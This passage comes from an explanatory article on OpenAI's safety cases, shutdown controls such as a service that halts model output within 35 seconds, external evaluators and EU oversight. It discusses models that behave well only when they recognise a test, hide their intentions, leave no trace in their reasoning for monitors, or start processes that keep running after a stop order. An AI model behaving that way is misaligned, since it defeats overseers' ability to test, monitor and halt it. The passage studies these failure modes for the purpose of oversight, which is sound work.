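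An engineer could prove that a set of network rules lets no traffic out, and Dalrymple has suggested a formally verified firewall as an early demonstration of ARIA's tools. But two of these disclosures involved configuration errors, which ARIA's call explicitly excludes from what it claims proofs can prevent. The proof would have to use the settings actually in force, and engineers would still need to monitor for outside connections during the test.

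### OpenAI's safety cases

After these incidents, OpenAI turned to safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it wrote that structured safety documents should be compulsory before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because models gain unexpected abilities as they improve, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

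By November, the safety cases were part of OpenAI's procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes measures for three stages: containing models during research, testing and monitoring them during internal use, and protecting against misuse after release. IT之家 reports that the safety-case process requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and that OpenAI expects this to slow its releases.

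Such a case rests mainly on tests, monitoring and containment. The tests are hard to interpret because a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. If a trustworthy model would pass a test 99% of the time, and one that hides its intentions would pass 95% of the time, a pass is only 1.04 times as likely from the trustworthy model, so it is very weak evidence that a model is trustworthy. Tests that the model cannot tell from real work would be much better evidence, but developers have to isolate a test more carefully the more realistic it is.

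One of the controls is precise enough for a formal proof. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must belong to an approved safety case. Whenever the job needs output from the model, a central service called Control Room checks whether the job may continue. After an order to stop, the model can produce output for at most 35 seconds, and if Control Room fails, the model produces nothing. Engineers could try to prove both properties by model checking. The proof would not cover what the agent had already done, such as starting a program on another computer that keeps running without the model.

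The reviewers who can say no are inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

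Since 16 November four outside organisations have also had agreements to examine parts of the evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. METR looks at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce looks for gaps in its alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training. Apollo Research is testing four claims, which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

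1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model can plan something without leaving a trace in its reasoning, a record of internal use that shows no problems may only mean that nobody noticed them.

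Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind the reports' conclusions, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

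OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The criticism matters because employees often know about problems that no document mentions, as the engineers at the Nimrod's base might have. The assessors' work is meant to complement the safety cases, and OpenAI has not announced any power for them to reject one.

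Public authorities have more power, but it is less clear how far that power reaches into research. The EU's AI Act sets special duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company assesses and reduces such risks, applies to models it has released, but to models in internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The July incident happened in a test and the September one during training. EU authorities therefore need to establish whether a company's duties begin early enough to cover tests, and whether the authorities can see the safety case for a training run before it starts.
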